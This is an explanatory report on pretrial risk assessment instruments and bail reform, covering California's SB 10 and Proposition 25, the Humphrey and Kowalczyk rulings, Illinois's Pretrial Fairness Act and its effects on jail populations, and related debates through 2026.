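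Imai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing many combinations of assumptions about the harm of cash bail and of arrests after bail. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the clearer the advantage of decisions made with the report. Treating arrests after bail as more serious also generally favoured the report, except for violent arrests when the calculation left out regret about the decision not taken. For some combinations, they could not tell from the data whether the report helped or harmed.

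Regret adds a loss when the other decision would have led to no arrest. It is meant to capture the wrong done by setting bail for someone who would not have been arrested without it. But the paper also applies a version of it to ROR when bail would have led to no arrest. For a safe person, both decisions lead to no arrest, so both carry regret. If an arrest is equally bad after either decision, the two regrets cancel, and the extra loss from unnecessary bail stays the same. If an arrest after bail counts half as much and regret about unnecessary bail is 0.5, the loss for a safe person is 0.25 under ROR and 0.7 under bail, so the extra loss from unnecessary bail rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

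In the Utah data, giving regret a little weight made the report look better in more cases, but the effect weakened as that weight grew. The researchers attribute this to the added penalty for releasing people whose arrests bail would have prevented. They acknowledge that ordinary penalties without regret can produce the same rankings when there are only two decisions and two outcomes. Regret adds something new only when judges have more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

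For each set of costs, the researchers also searched for the best decision rule that used no more than two questions about each defendant. With a small amount of regret, counting missed court dates after bail as well as after ROR led to a rule that used substantially less cash bail. A court with the same data and the same cost for bail could therefore choose a very different rule depending on whether it considered only risk on release.

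The paper does not build a triage score that a judge could use. To build one, a court would need good estimates of how bail changes the behaviour of different kinds of defendants, and officials would have to say how harmful they consider bail, missed court dates and arrests.

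## California's vote on replacing money bail with risk scores

In the Wisconsin and Utah trials, judges received a risk score as advice. Under Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which California passed in 2018, many people with low scores would have gone home without a judge's involvement, and people with high scores would have stayed in jail until arraignment. The law would also have ended money bail. It never took effect because opponents forced a referendum on it. Some people who wanted the law defeated had spent years campaigning against money bail.

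### Who would have gone home under SB 10

SB 10, the California Legislature's *Pretrial release or detention* (2018), would have released most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours without a risk score. Nearly everyone else would have gone through Pretrial Assessment Services, run by the court or a public agency such as the county probation department. Its staff would have used a risk assessment instrument to rate each person as low, medium or high risk.

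| Risk level | Before arraignment | From arraignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff release the person | Judge releases the person unless the prosecutor seeks detention |
| Medium | Staff release or hold the person under a local court rule | Same as for low risk |
| High | Neither staff nor a judge may release the person | Same, but some high-risk people are presumed too dangerous to release |

A long list of exceptions would have overridden even a low score. Suppose police arrest a woman for shoplifting while she has a trespassing case open. The pending case alone would bar staff from releasing her. She would wait in jail for arraignment unless her county's court offered an earlier review and a judge released her.

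Prosecutors would have had to request a hearing to hold someone until trial. The judge could then have ordered detention only on clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably assure public safety or the person's return to court, much as under the federal Act of 1984. A high score would have created a presumption of detention only when combined with another factor, such as a recent conviction for a serious felony or being on formal probation or parole at the time of arrest. People accused of violent felonies would have faced the presumption whatever their score.

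Each local court could have picked an instrument from a state list, but a state panel of four experts and three judicial officers would have decided which scores counted as low, medium or high. Courts would have had discretion mainly over medium-risk people before arraignment. A court could have added reasons to hold them, but could not have made the whole group ineligible for release by staff. People with the same medium score and the same charge could therefore have been released overnight in one county and jailed in another. The law defined high risk only as a "significant" level of risk, so the panel would also have had to decide what probability counted as high, a question Congress had left open in 1984.

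### The sponsors who turned against the bill

Los Angeles Community Action Network's *Los Angeles Community Groups Join Statewide Call to Stop Deceptive Senate Bill* (2018) names four co-sponsors that had backed an earlier version of the bill but withdrew in August 2018: the ACLU, the California Public Defenders Association, Essie Justice Group and Silicon Valley De-Bug. According to San Jose Inside's *California Ends Money Bail*, the bill's sponsors thought it could not pass without the state's judicial leadership and probation chiefs, who largely drove the late revisions.

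Silicon Valley De-Bug, which works with the families of people in jail, explained that the new bill let scores help decide who stayed in jail, whereas the original had let them inform only the conditions of release. De-Bug also objected to letting law enforcement run the assessments. A court could use its own staff, but the bill required any existing outside agency that ran the assessments to have experience employing peace officers, except in Santa Clara County.

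De-Bug also complained that the new version no longer required data on race. The final law left race out of the figures that courts had to report. It called for an independent evaluation by race and income, but only if the legislature paid for one.

The ACLU of California said that SB 10 could not guarantee a substantial reduction in pretrial detention. Public defender Jeff Adachi thought it gave nearly all the power to the judges who had been using high bail to keep poor people in jail (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). Human Rights Watch (2018) called the low, medium and high risk categories "policy choices," since whoever runs an instrument can make the high-risk group as large as they like.

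Although other advocates withdrew their support, Disability Rights California (2018) backed the amended bill as a compromise that would be fairer to the accused and free up money for social services. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on August 28, 2018.

### The campaign over Proposition 25

The referendum qualified for the ballot in January 2019, which suspended SB 10 until the vote in November 2020. A yes vote on Proposition 25 would have put the law into effect. Bail companies had a great deal to lose, having collected about $560 million in fees in California in 2018, according to *Proposition 25* (2020) by the Legislative Analyst's Office.

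The California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Prop 25*, prints arguments from both sides. Supporters, including a district attorney and the vice-chair of the Legislative Black Caucus, argued that money bail freed rich people accused of violence and jailed poor people accused of minor offenses. They cited Kenneth Humphrey, a senior citizen who was accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne and spent nearly a year in jail because he could not pay bail. De-Bug had earlier cited his case against SB 10, arguing that the bill would probably have presumed he should be detained.

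A retired judge, a crime victims' group and the president of the state NAACP signed the opponents' official argument. They defended bail as a right and a proven way of getting people to court, and warned of crime, new costs and computer profiling that would discriminate against minorities. Supporters answered that insurance companies were paying for the campaign to protect their profits.

Both campaigns simplified the question of who would decide whether a person stayed in jail. Supporters wrote, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." Judges would have decided on detention until trial, but before arraignment a high score would have kept people in jail and no judge could have released them. Opponents wrote of a relative stuck in jail "at the mercy of computers," which was a reasonably good description of the days before arraignment but a poor one of the later hearings.

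The opponents were more accurate about cost than the supporters, who promised savings but counted only the reduction in jail costs. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the new system to cost several hundred million dollars a year, less than 1% of the state's General Fund budget, and to save counties perhaps tens of millions in jail costs.

Human Rights Watch (2020) also urged a no vote, but it opposed money bail as well as risk scores. Its researcher John Raphling argued that judges were already using high bail to keep people in jail, and that under the new law they could order detention without setting a bail amount. The group wanted the law to require release for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies, with a full hearing for anyone the state still wanted to detain. The ACLU of Northern California shared many of the group's objections to SB 10, but its director said it would not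 side with the bail industry to overturn the law, according to IVN.

Human Rights Watch predicted that SB 10 would probably put more people in jail before trial. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected SB 10 to reduce that number, but noted that some people who could have paid for their release would stay in jail. New Jersey, the closest precedent, supports the office's forecast, since long jail stays there fell by about a third. But New Jersey's results depended heavily on local prosecutors' requests for detention, and California's prosecutors might have requested it more often.

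Reformers had to choose between keeping money bail, which they had been fighting, and replacing it with a law that might make things worse. SPUR's voter guide, *CA Prop 25*, warned that if money bail survived the vote, it might be extremely difficult to get rid of later.

Voters rejected the measure, as the League of Women Voters of California's *Prop 25* records. A no vote could express support for money bail, distrust of algorithms or both, so the result does not show what voters thought of risk scores. Most California courts and counties were already using the scores, so the state kept both risk assessment and money bail.

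### Reformers divide over scores

The dispute in California was part of a national one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* summarises a July 2018 statement against replacing money bail with risk assessment, signed by more than 100 organisations. The groups wanted fewer arrests, an end to money bail and strict limits on detention. They also proposed ways to reduce the harm where courts used risk scores anyway. One signer from Philadelphia's public defender office thought the instruments could help in carefully limited circumstances.

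The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund pays bail for people who cannot afford it. New York City's older instrument had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95% of the fund's clients made every court date. Even if everyone who missed a date came from the 88%, about 94% of that group made every date. This is some evidence that the cut-off was too strict, and that people return to court when the money at stake belongs to somebody else. It doesn't show that the instrument ranked people wrongly, because the fund's clients may have differed from other defendants with the same scores.

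A year later, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, announced that 27 academics had signed an open statement on the technical flaws of these instruments. In the copy sent to an Illinois court commission, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) object first that the instruments predict the wrong things. A judge needs to know whether a defendant is likely to flee or cause serious harm, but Colorado's instrument counted any new criminal filing as a risk to public safety, even one from a traffic stop.

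Their second objection concerns violence. In the data used to build the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), 92% of people flagged for violence had no arrest for a violent crime, compared with 98% of people who weren't flagged. The most accurate guess for any defendant, flagged or not, is therefore "no violence." They also claim that no instrument can distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, because the margin of error around an individual's estimate can be as wide as 20% to 60%.

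This second claim goes too far. By their own figures, flagged people were about four times as likely to have a violent arrest, 8% against 2%. A group's rate can be estimated fairly precisely even when each person's outcome is very uncertain. If 80 of 1,000 flagged people had a violent arrest, the estimated rate for such people would be 8%, give or take about two points. The figures do support Mayson's point that a flag is a poor reason to jail someone.

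Barabas and colleagues also write that most instruments are proprietary and that defendants cannot inspect them. That is true of COMPAS, but not of the PSA or the New York and Kentucky instruments. Their remaining argument, that arrest and conviction records reflect unequal policing, is harder to answer, and they think the problem has no technical fix.

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted these instruments, accepted that argument. In a statement quoted by The Appeal, it said the instruments "can no longer be a part of our solution," regardless of their science, brand or age. Its *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), published in November, the month of California's vote, called the scores "very weak guesses about the future." It reported that the PSA's predictions of missed court dates had an AUC of 0.644, where 0.5 is equivalent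 to guessing.

### What defenders of scores replied

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which funded the PSA, told the civil rights groups that it also wanted less detention and more transparency, and that risk assessment had a valuable role in achieving both. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022), Desmarais, Monahan and Austin addressed the concerns about detention and race that had led prominent organisations to go from supporting the instruments to opposing them. NAPSA (2024), the association of pretrial services agencies, reviewed the research and reported that most studies had found no bias in the instruments. That result depends on how bias is defined in each study, because a score can be calibrated by race and still have error rates that differ between races.

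Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* defends the scores because they rank people from lower to higher risk, even when nobody can say exactly how high a given person's risk is. It argues that insisting on deciding without data would be extreme. If courts dropped the scores, judges would probably decide in a few minutes from the same criminal records, and they could still set bail.

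The evidence on whether judges do better than scores is mixed. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made outcomes worse when they overrode the scores, but the Dane County judge set unnecessary bail less often than the PSA alone would have. The argument for scores is strongest where judges jail many people whom a score would release, as in Utah, and weakest where the score's cut-offs are harsher than the judge's decisions.

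The critics also argued that there were alternatives to both money bail and risk scores. A legislature can limit detention by charge, as Human Rights Watch proposed, or abolish money bail, as Illinois later did. In California, the courts imposed the limits rather than the legislature.

### Humphrey, Kowalczyk and the rules in 2026

While SB 10 was on hold, the legislature passed Senate Bill 36, a separate law on risk assessment instruments. LegiScan's *Pretrial release* (2019) lists it under October 2019. The law requires validation, which checks whether the scores predict what people do after release.

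The California Supreme Court ruled in Kenneth Humphrey's case, *In re Humphrey* (2021), that judges generally may not keep people in jail only because they cannot afford bail. Judges had to consider how much a person could pay and whether a less restrictive alternative to jail would be enough. Practice still varied widely across the state, according to The Bail Project's *The Kowalczyk Ruling Is a Warning to Courts*, and the court had not settled which defendants a judge could refuse to release at all.

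It answered that question on April 30, 2026, in *In re Kowalczyk*. According to The Marshall Project (2026), Kowalczyk was charged with a nonviolent crime involving a small sum. He had more than 60 convictions and a long history of breaking release conditions, which almost any instrument would rate as high risk, and he scored in the highest risk category. A judge set bail at $75,000. When he asked for less, the judge revoked bail, and he spent six months in jail before pleading no contest to misdemeanor identity theft.

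The justices ruled unanimously that courts may deny bail only in the circumstances listed in the state constitution. Sierra Daily News' *California Supreme Court Ruling Transforms Bail Procedures and Pretrial Release Practices* (2026) describes these as capital cases, violent felonies and sexual assaults where release would probably lead to great bodily harm, and felony threats that the accused is likely to carry out. In other cases, a judge who sets bail must generally choose an amount "reasonably attainable" for the defendant, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court limits limits on bail* (2026) explains.

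A judge can therefore no longer hold someone like Kowalczyk until trial because of a high score. Eligibility for detention now depends on the charge, and a forecast matters only for people who are eligible. For them, the judge must predict great bodily harm, a narrower outcome than most instruments measure. If 8% of people with the PSA's violence flag are arrested for any violent crime, the flag alone hardly shows that serious injury is likely.

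The ruling would also have limited SB 10, which allowed detention only where the state constitution permitted it. If voters had approved the law, judges would now have to release nonviolent defendants with high scores and could not require money bail. In 2020 nobody could be sure the court would read the constitution this way, so the critics reasonably feared broad detention.

California judges in 2026 can still set money bail, but they must first consider a defendant's ability to pay and nonfinancial options, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California bail ruling may reshape who stays in jail before trial* (2026). They can also still use a risk score to help choose release conditions such as supervision.

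The San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026) said in May that the ruling had made the continued detention of many of its clients unlawful. In August the city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, objected that the ruling would free more people accused of nonviolent crimes. ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026) reports her example, a man accused of torturing a kitten who was released and then failed to appear in court. One case cannot show how often that will happen, but it illustrates that the court limited detention for nonviolent defendants even when they are correctly predicted to miss court.

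## Illinois's end to money bail and the national reaction

Illinois abolished money bail on September 18, 2023. Two years later, it was still the only state to have done so completely, according to *Trump seeks to end cashless bail* (Tuquero, 2025). The state's Pretrial Fairness Act lets judges jail people before trial only on certain charges, at a prosecutor's request and after a hearing. Risk scores are optional in Illinois, unlike in New Jersey, which built its reform around one.

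*A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) traces the law to a commission that the Illinois Supreme Court formed in 2017. The legislature passed the law in January 2021 as part of a larger package, the SAFE-T Act. Sheriffs and prosecutors sued to stop it, but the court upheld it five to two in July 2023.

### Who can be held, and on what proof

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a bill to amend the Act, reprints the current rules on detention. The eligible charges include murder, robbery, residential burglary, sex offences, domestic battery, violations of protection orders and many gun offences. They also include felonies that carry a mandatory prison sentence. For these charges the prosecutor may file a petition to detain, and must then prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

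- The proof is evident, or the presumption great, that the defendant committed the offence.
- The defendant poses a "real and present threat" to a person or the community, based on specific facts of the case.
- No release conditions can mitigate that threat.

A prosecutor can also seek detention for "willful flight" on most felony charges, but judges rarely order it on that ground. One missed court date is not enough to show willful flight. A judge who orders detention must explain in writing why milder conditions would not work, and must reconsider the order at each later appearance. The trial must start within 90 days, not counting some delays.

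Under the statute, risk assessment tools "may not be used as the sole basis to deny pretrial release." A companion section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, lets a judge use a regularly validated tool to help choose release conditions. The defence must receive the scoring system and may challenge its validity.

If a man is charged with misdemeanor shoplifting, the judge must release him at his first appearance even if he has the highest possible risk scores, because the charge is not eligible for detention. If a woman is charged with armed robbery, the judge may jail her despite the lowest possible scores, but only if the prosecutor files a petition and proves the case for detention.

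The charge and the prosecutor's choice limit detention much more than the "sole basis" rule does. A judge at a detention hearing always has the charge and an account of the alleged crime, so the judge can easily cite something besides the score.

### Low scores in a Chicago courtroom

Cook County, which includes Chicago, gives its judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 167 detention hearings that volunteers watched at the county's main criminal courthouse in May and June 2025. Judges ordered detention in 74% of the hearings. Two-thirds of the cases were for possessing a gun illegally, not for firing one.

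About 30% of the defendants scored 1 for failure to appear and 1 or 2 for new arrests. Under the PSA's rules, people with these scores have no convictions, no other pending case and no missed court dates on record. A new-arrest score of 2 usually means only that the person is 22 or younger. Judges jailed 58.7% of this group and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring. These percentages fit a group of 46 people, 27 of them jailed and 10 monitored.

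Segal and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to take the scores into account as they are supposed to, although the statute permits judges to use a score without requiring it. The low scorers were less likely to go to jail than defendants as a whole, which could mean that judges gave the scores some weight or that they noticed the same clean records themselves. Watching hearings can't show which explanation is correct.

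The result also doesn't apply to low scorers in general, because prosecutors had sought detention in these cases. The volunteers had 90 minutes of training, did not see hearings for most sex offences and homicides, and worked for a network that had campaigned for the Act. But observers of the same hearing agreed more than 90% of the time on every question, and a judge's decision on detention is fairly easy to record.

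The volunteers repeatedly heard judges argue that an ankle monitor would not stop someone from getting another gun. This argument could apply to anyone charged with gun possession, although the statute requires judges to decide each case individually. New York City's judges also departed from release recommendations most often in weapons cases.

### The fall in jail populations and the rebound

Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice is evaluating the Act. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that average jail populations fell in the first year by 14% in Cook and other urban counties and by 25% in rural ones. The fall in the first three months was larger than past trends would predict, according to an earlier brief from the center, so the law probably caused much of it.

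By July 2025, the statewide pretrial jail population was still below its level before the Act, but much of the early drop had disappeared. Cook, Lake and Kane counties held more people awaiting trial than they had under money bail.

The jail population in Cook County, which includes Chicago, fell by nearly 800 people by January 2024, then grew by more than 1,200 over the next 18 months. Olson, Griffin and Stemen studied the increase in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* and found that the number of eligible cases hardly changed. Prosecutors sought detention in about 30% of those cases in the first year after money bail ended and in 44% by June 2025, while the share of petitions that judges granted rose from 60% to 67%. As a result, judges jailed about 18 of every 100 people with an eligible charge in the first year and about 29 by mid-2025.

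The jail admitted 3,084 more people in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. The researchers estimated where they came from:

| Source of the increase | Extra admissions |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors filed more petitions based on danger | 1,068 |
| Judges granted more of those petitions | 201 |
| Changes in cases eligible for detention only because of flight | 96 |
| People without an eligible charge, jailed soon after their first appearance | 1,143 |
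| Other causes, probably parole or probation revocations and outside warrants | 576 |

The first row probably reflects a change of prosecutor. Eileen O'Neill Burke became Cook County State's Attorney in December 2024, about when the petition rate began to rise. Her critics say she has prosecutors file petitions automatically on certain charges, however weak the evidence. Even so, the county's new filing and grant rates are close to those in the rest of Illinois.

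The fourth row reflects jailings that the list of eligible charges does not prevent. The court can jail a released person for up to 30 days for missing a required hearing. It can also revoke release after a new felony or serious misdemeanor charge, even if neither the old charge nor the new one was initially eligible for detention. The shoplifter whom the judge had to release could later be jailed for either reason. Admissions for retail theft doubled, from 709 to 1,437. Olson and colleagues think missed hearings and new charges explain most of the fourth row, but they inferred this from the timing of the admissions.

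Many more people are also under pretrial supervision. The number of people either in jail before trial or under supervision rose by 17% statewide between July 2023 and July 2025, and supervision in rural counties grew by 138%. The Act is probably not the main reason, because in 2023 the state began offering supervision to counties that had never had it. Before that, most rural judges could only release people or require money.

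In April 2026 the criminologist David Olson, who leads the Loyola evaluation with Don Stemen, updated McLean County officials. WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026) reports that jail populations in many counties had returned nearly to their old levels or risen above them. Statewide, about two people were under pretrial supervision for each one in jail, but McLean County had more people in jail than under supervision.

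Olson described the law as one policy that 102 counties carry out in 102 ways. *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin, 2024) reports that in the first year, prosecutors sought detention in 15% to 95% of eligible cases, depending on the county.

### Court attendance, new charges and crime

The failure-to-appear rate was about 17% before the law and 15% in its first year, figures that Olson called statistically very similar. In 2026 he said the rate still had not changed much. Griffin, who works with Olson, was more cautious in 2024, writing that courts had not issued more warrants for missed hearings but that the centre was still studying attendance itself. A count of warrants would not show a change in attendance if judges became more or less willing to issue them.

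There is less evidence on rearrest. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) cites Cook County court data showing that 94% of more than 177,000 people released had not been charged with a new offence against a person, which leaves more than 10,000 who had. The figure excludes new charges for theft, drugs and gun possession, and some people had been out for only a few weeks. Without the same figure for people released on money bail, it cannot show whether the law made new offences more or less common.

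Reported violent crime fell by 7.6% and property crime by 14.6% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, according to WTTW's *It’s Been a Year Since Illinois Eliminated Cash Bail*. Olson said that the researchers did not credit the Act with the drop, and that crime might have fallen further without it. Crime was also falling nationwide. The figures make it very unlikely that the law caused a large increase in crime, but they could hide a modest increase in crime by people awaiting trial.

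The Civic Federation's *Evaluation of the Pretrial Fairness Act's Implementation in Cook County* notes that the county had already adopted many of the new procedures before 2023. Since 2017, for instance, an order had required its judges to set bail that defendants could reasonably pay. The change in September 2023 was therefore smaller there than in a county that had relied on high bail, so before-and-after comparisons of Cook County may understate the effect of ending money bail.

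The clearest changes are in the hearings. In urban counties, the median detention hearing went from 4 minutes to 16, with more discussion of the evidence and of danger to particular people. In small rural counties, about a third of defendants used to have a lawyer when a judge set bail, and now all of them have one when a judge sets conditions or considers detention. Defendants had been posting about $140 million a year in bail, which they and their families now keep.

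The Act directed a state board to collect data on rearrests and missed hearings, and to compare judges' decisions with risk scores. According to the Coalition to End Money Bond, the board and the courts' administrative office have not published the required reports, and two organisations have sued to obtain them.

### Opponents and victims

Few critics in Illinois argue that money is a good test of who should go home. In *Three things to know three years later*, Tabor and Kapoor (2026) accept that a dangerous person with money could always buy release. They write for Illinois Policy, a group that wants the law changed, and they object that the Act stops judges from acting on danger. Almost half of the people arrested in Cook County cannot be detained at their first appearance. Tabor and Kapoor want to make petitions easier to file and to allow detention of repeat offenders and of people who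 threaten property or animals.

They also write that, among similar defendants, more were released after the law and more were charged with new offences while on release. This could happen even if released people behaved no differently. If a fifth of released people face new charges, a court that releases 90 of 100 people instead of 80 will see 18 people charged instead of 16. Those two extra cases still have victims, and supporters have to argue that keeping the other eight of the ten additional people out of jail is worth that harm.

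Tabor and Kapoor overstate some of the limits on pretrial detention. They say that many low-level charges never allow it, no matter how often a person faces the same charge, but a new arrest during release can lead to revocation. They also suggest that a Chicago man known for torturing kittens would probably have been ineligible for detention. Felony animal torture is an eligible charge, though the prosecutor would have to prove a threat to people.

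Bloomington's police chief, Jamal Simington, said his department often hears from victims who are traumatised again when the person they accused comes home, a problem that crime totals do not capture. The Act requires prosecutors to notify victims of a detention hearing and tell them they can seek a protective order there. But during the first year, prosecutors did not seek detention in most misdemeanor domestic battery cases, although the charge is eligible for it. Olson told the chief that the effect on victims is hard to measure statewide.

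Kim Foxx, Burke's predecessor, argued in 2024 that cash bail was no guide to public safety. Under the Act, someone a judge finds too dangerous to release cannot pay to get out.

### The 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order against "cashless bail" on August 25, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Steps To End Cashless Bail To Protect Americans* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to list states and cities that had "substantially eliminated cash bail" for crimes that pose a clear threat to public safety. Federal agencies were then to identify grants and contracts that the government might suspend or terminate.

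The order's stated aim is to jail people who are known threats, but it selects places by whether they use money bail. A state or county could be listed even if it was jailing more people than before, as Cook County was. The order's definition would not cover a county that released everyone accused of violence on $100 bail.

The order could not restore money bail by itself, because state law governs state courts. Bail reform advocates told WGLT (2025) that the president lacked the power to withhold federal funds, citing a recent ruling that had blocked a similar attempt. Phillip Givens, a rural prosecutor who had sued to stop the Act, welcomed the attention and told WTTW that it might lead to a U.S. Supreme Court case (*Trump Threatens Illinois' Federal Funding Over Elimination of Cash Bail*).

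Illinois still had no money bail in September 2026. Bills introduced in the 2025–26 session would change the detention hearing instead:

- The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1482* would lower the burden of proof to a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3089* (2026) would allow 72 hours instead of 48 to prepare for a postponed hearing on the more serious felonies.
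- HB5249 would require judges to explain in writing why they refused to detain someone, and would add to the state's data the number of petitions each judge grants and denies.

### The 2026 dispute in Chicago

In August 2026 a Cook County judge refused to jail a driver who had struck and killed a young woman, and put him on electronic monitoring instead. Susana Mendoza, the state comptroller and a candidate for mayor of Chicago, criticised the judge. CWB Chicago, a crime news site, called him the county's "most forgiving judge" and reported that he denied more detention petitions than some of his colleagues.

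The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Mendoza Exploits Tragedy, Attacking a Cook County judge* (2026) defended the decision. The driver had no felony convictions and the lowest possible score on both PSA scales. The Coalition also argued that such attacks intimidate judges at a time when many face threats.

Based on Kentucky's experience, Albright had suggested that a recommendation to release protects a judge from blame. In this case, even the lowest possible scores gave the judge little protection. HB5249 proposes a public count of denied petitions, which could add to the pressure on judges. The count would show which judges are lenient, but not whether the people they released came back to court or committed new crimes.

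A second dispute concerns people on electronic monitors. The Act guarantees them two periods a week to leave home for errands such as shopping and medical appointments. In September 2026, the *Chicago Tribune*'s editorial board supported Burke's call to repeal the Act's protections for people on monitors, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Chicago Tribune Calls to Repeal Human Rights Protections* (2026). The court-watchers had heard judges cite this free movement as a reason to jail people instead of monitoring them. Repeal might therefore persuade some judges to release more people, but under restrictions closer to those of jail.

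### Connecticut's narrower reform

Connecticut's 2017 law kept money bail for felonies but ended it for most misdemeanors, with exceptions for domestic violence and for defendants whom a judge considers a serious risk. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports a Vera Institute of Justice analysis showing that Connecticut held an average of just under 4,000 people before trial in 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. The number fell by roughly 12% between 2016 and June 2026, so the title's claim is true only of the period since 2019.

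Vera's researchers blame high bail and long stays for the lack of progress. The median bail is $50,000, compared with about $5,000 in the other states they studied, and the median stay is 42 days. The average daily number of people booked for failing to appear also rose, from 180 in 2019 to 311 in 2026. Connecticut's law largely did not affect felony cases with high bail. Illinois ended money bail in every case, but its jails filled again because of detention petitions and, probably, release violations.

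### R Street's proposal for an earlier score

The R Street Institute, a policy research group, would give risk assessment a larger role than Illinois does. Its *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (October 2026) recommends that states require a validated risk assessment at the earliest bail decision. The assessment would replace schedules that set bail by offence, and courts would have to recheck its accuracy periodically. As in Illinois, the score could never be the only reason to detain someone.

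R Street also suggests letting officials use the score to release eligible people before they see a judge, much as California's Senate Bill 10 would have done. The proposal does not rule out release based on a low score alone. Such releases could spare some people a night or two in jail, but a state would still have to decide which scores qualify for release and who may be jailed after a hearing.
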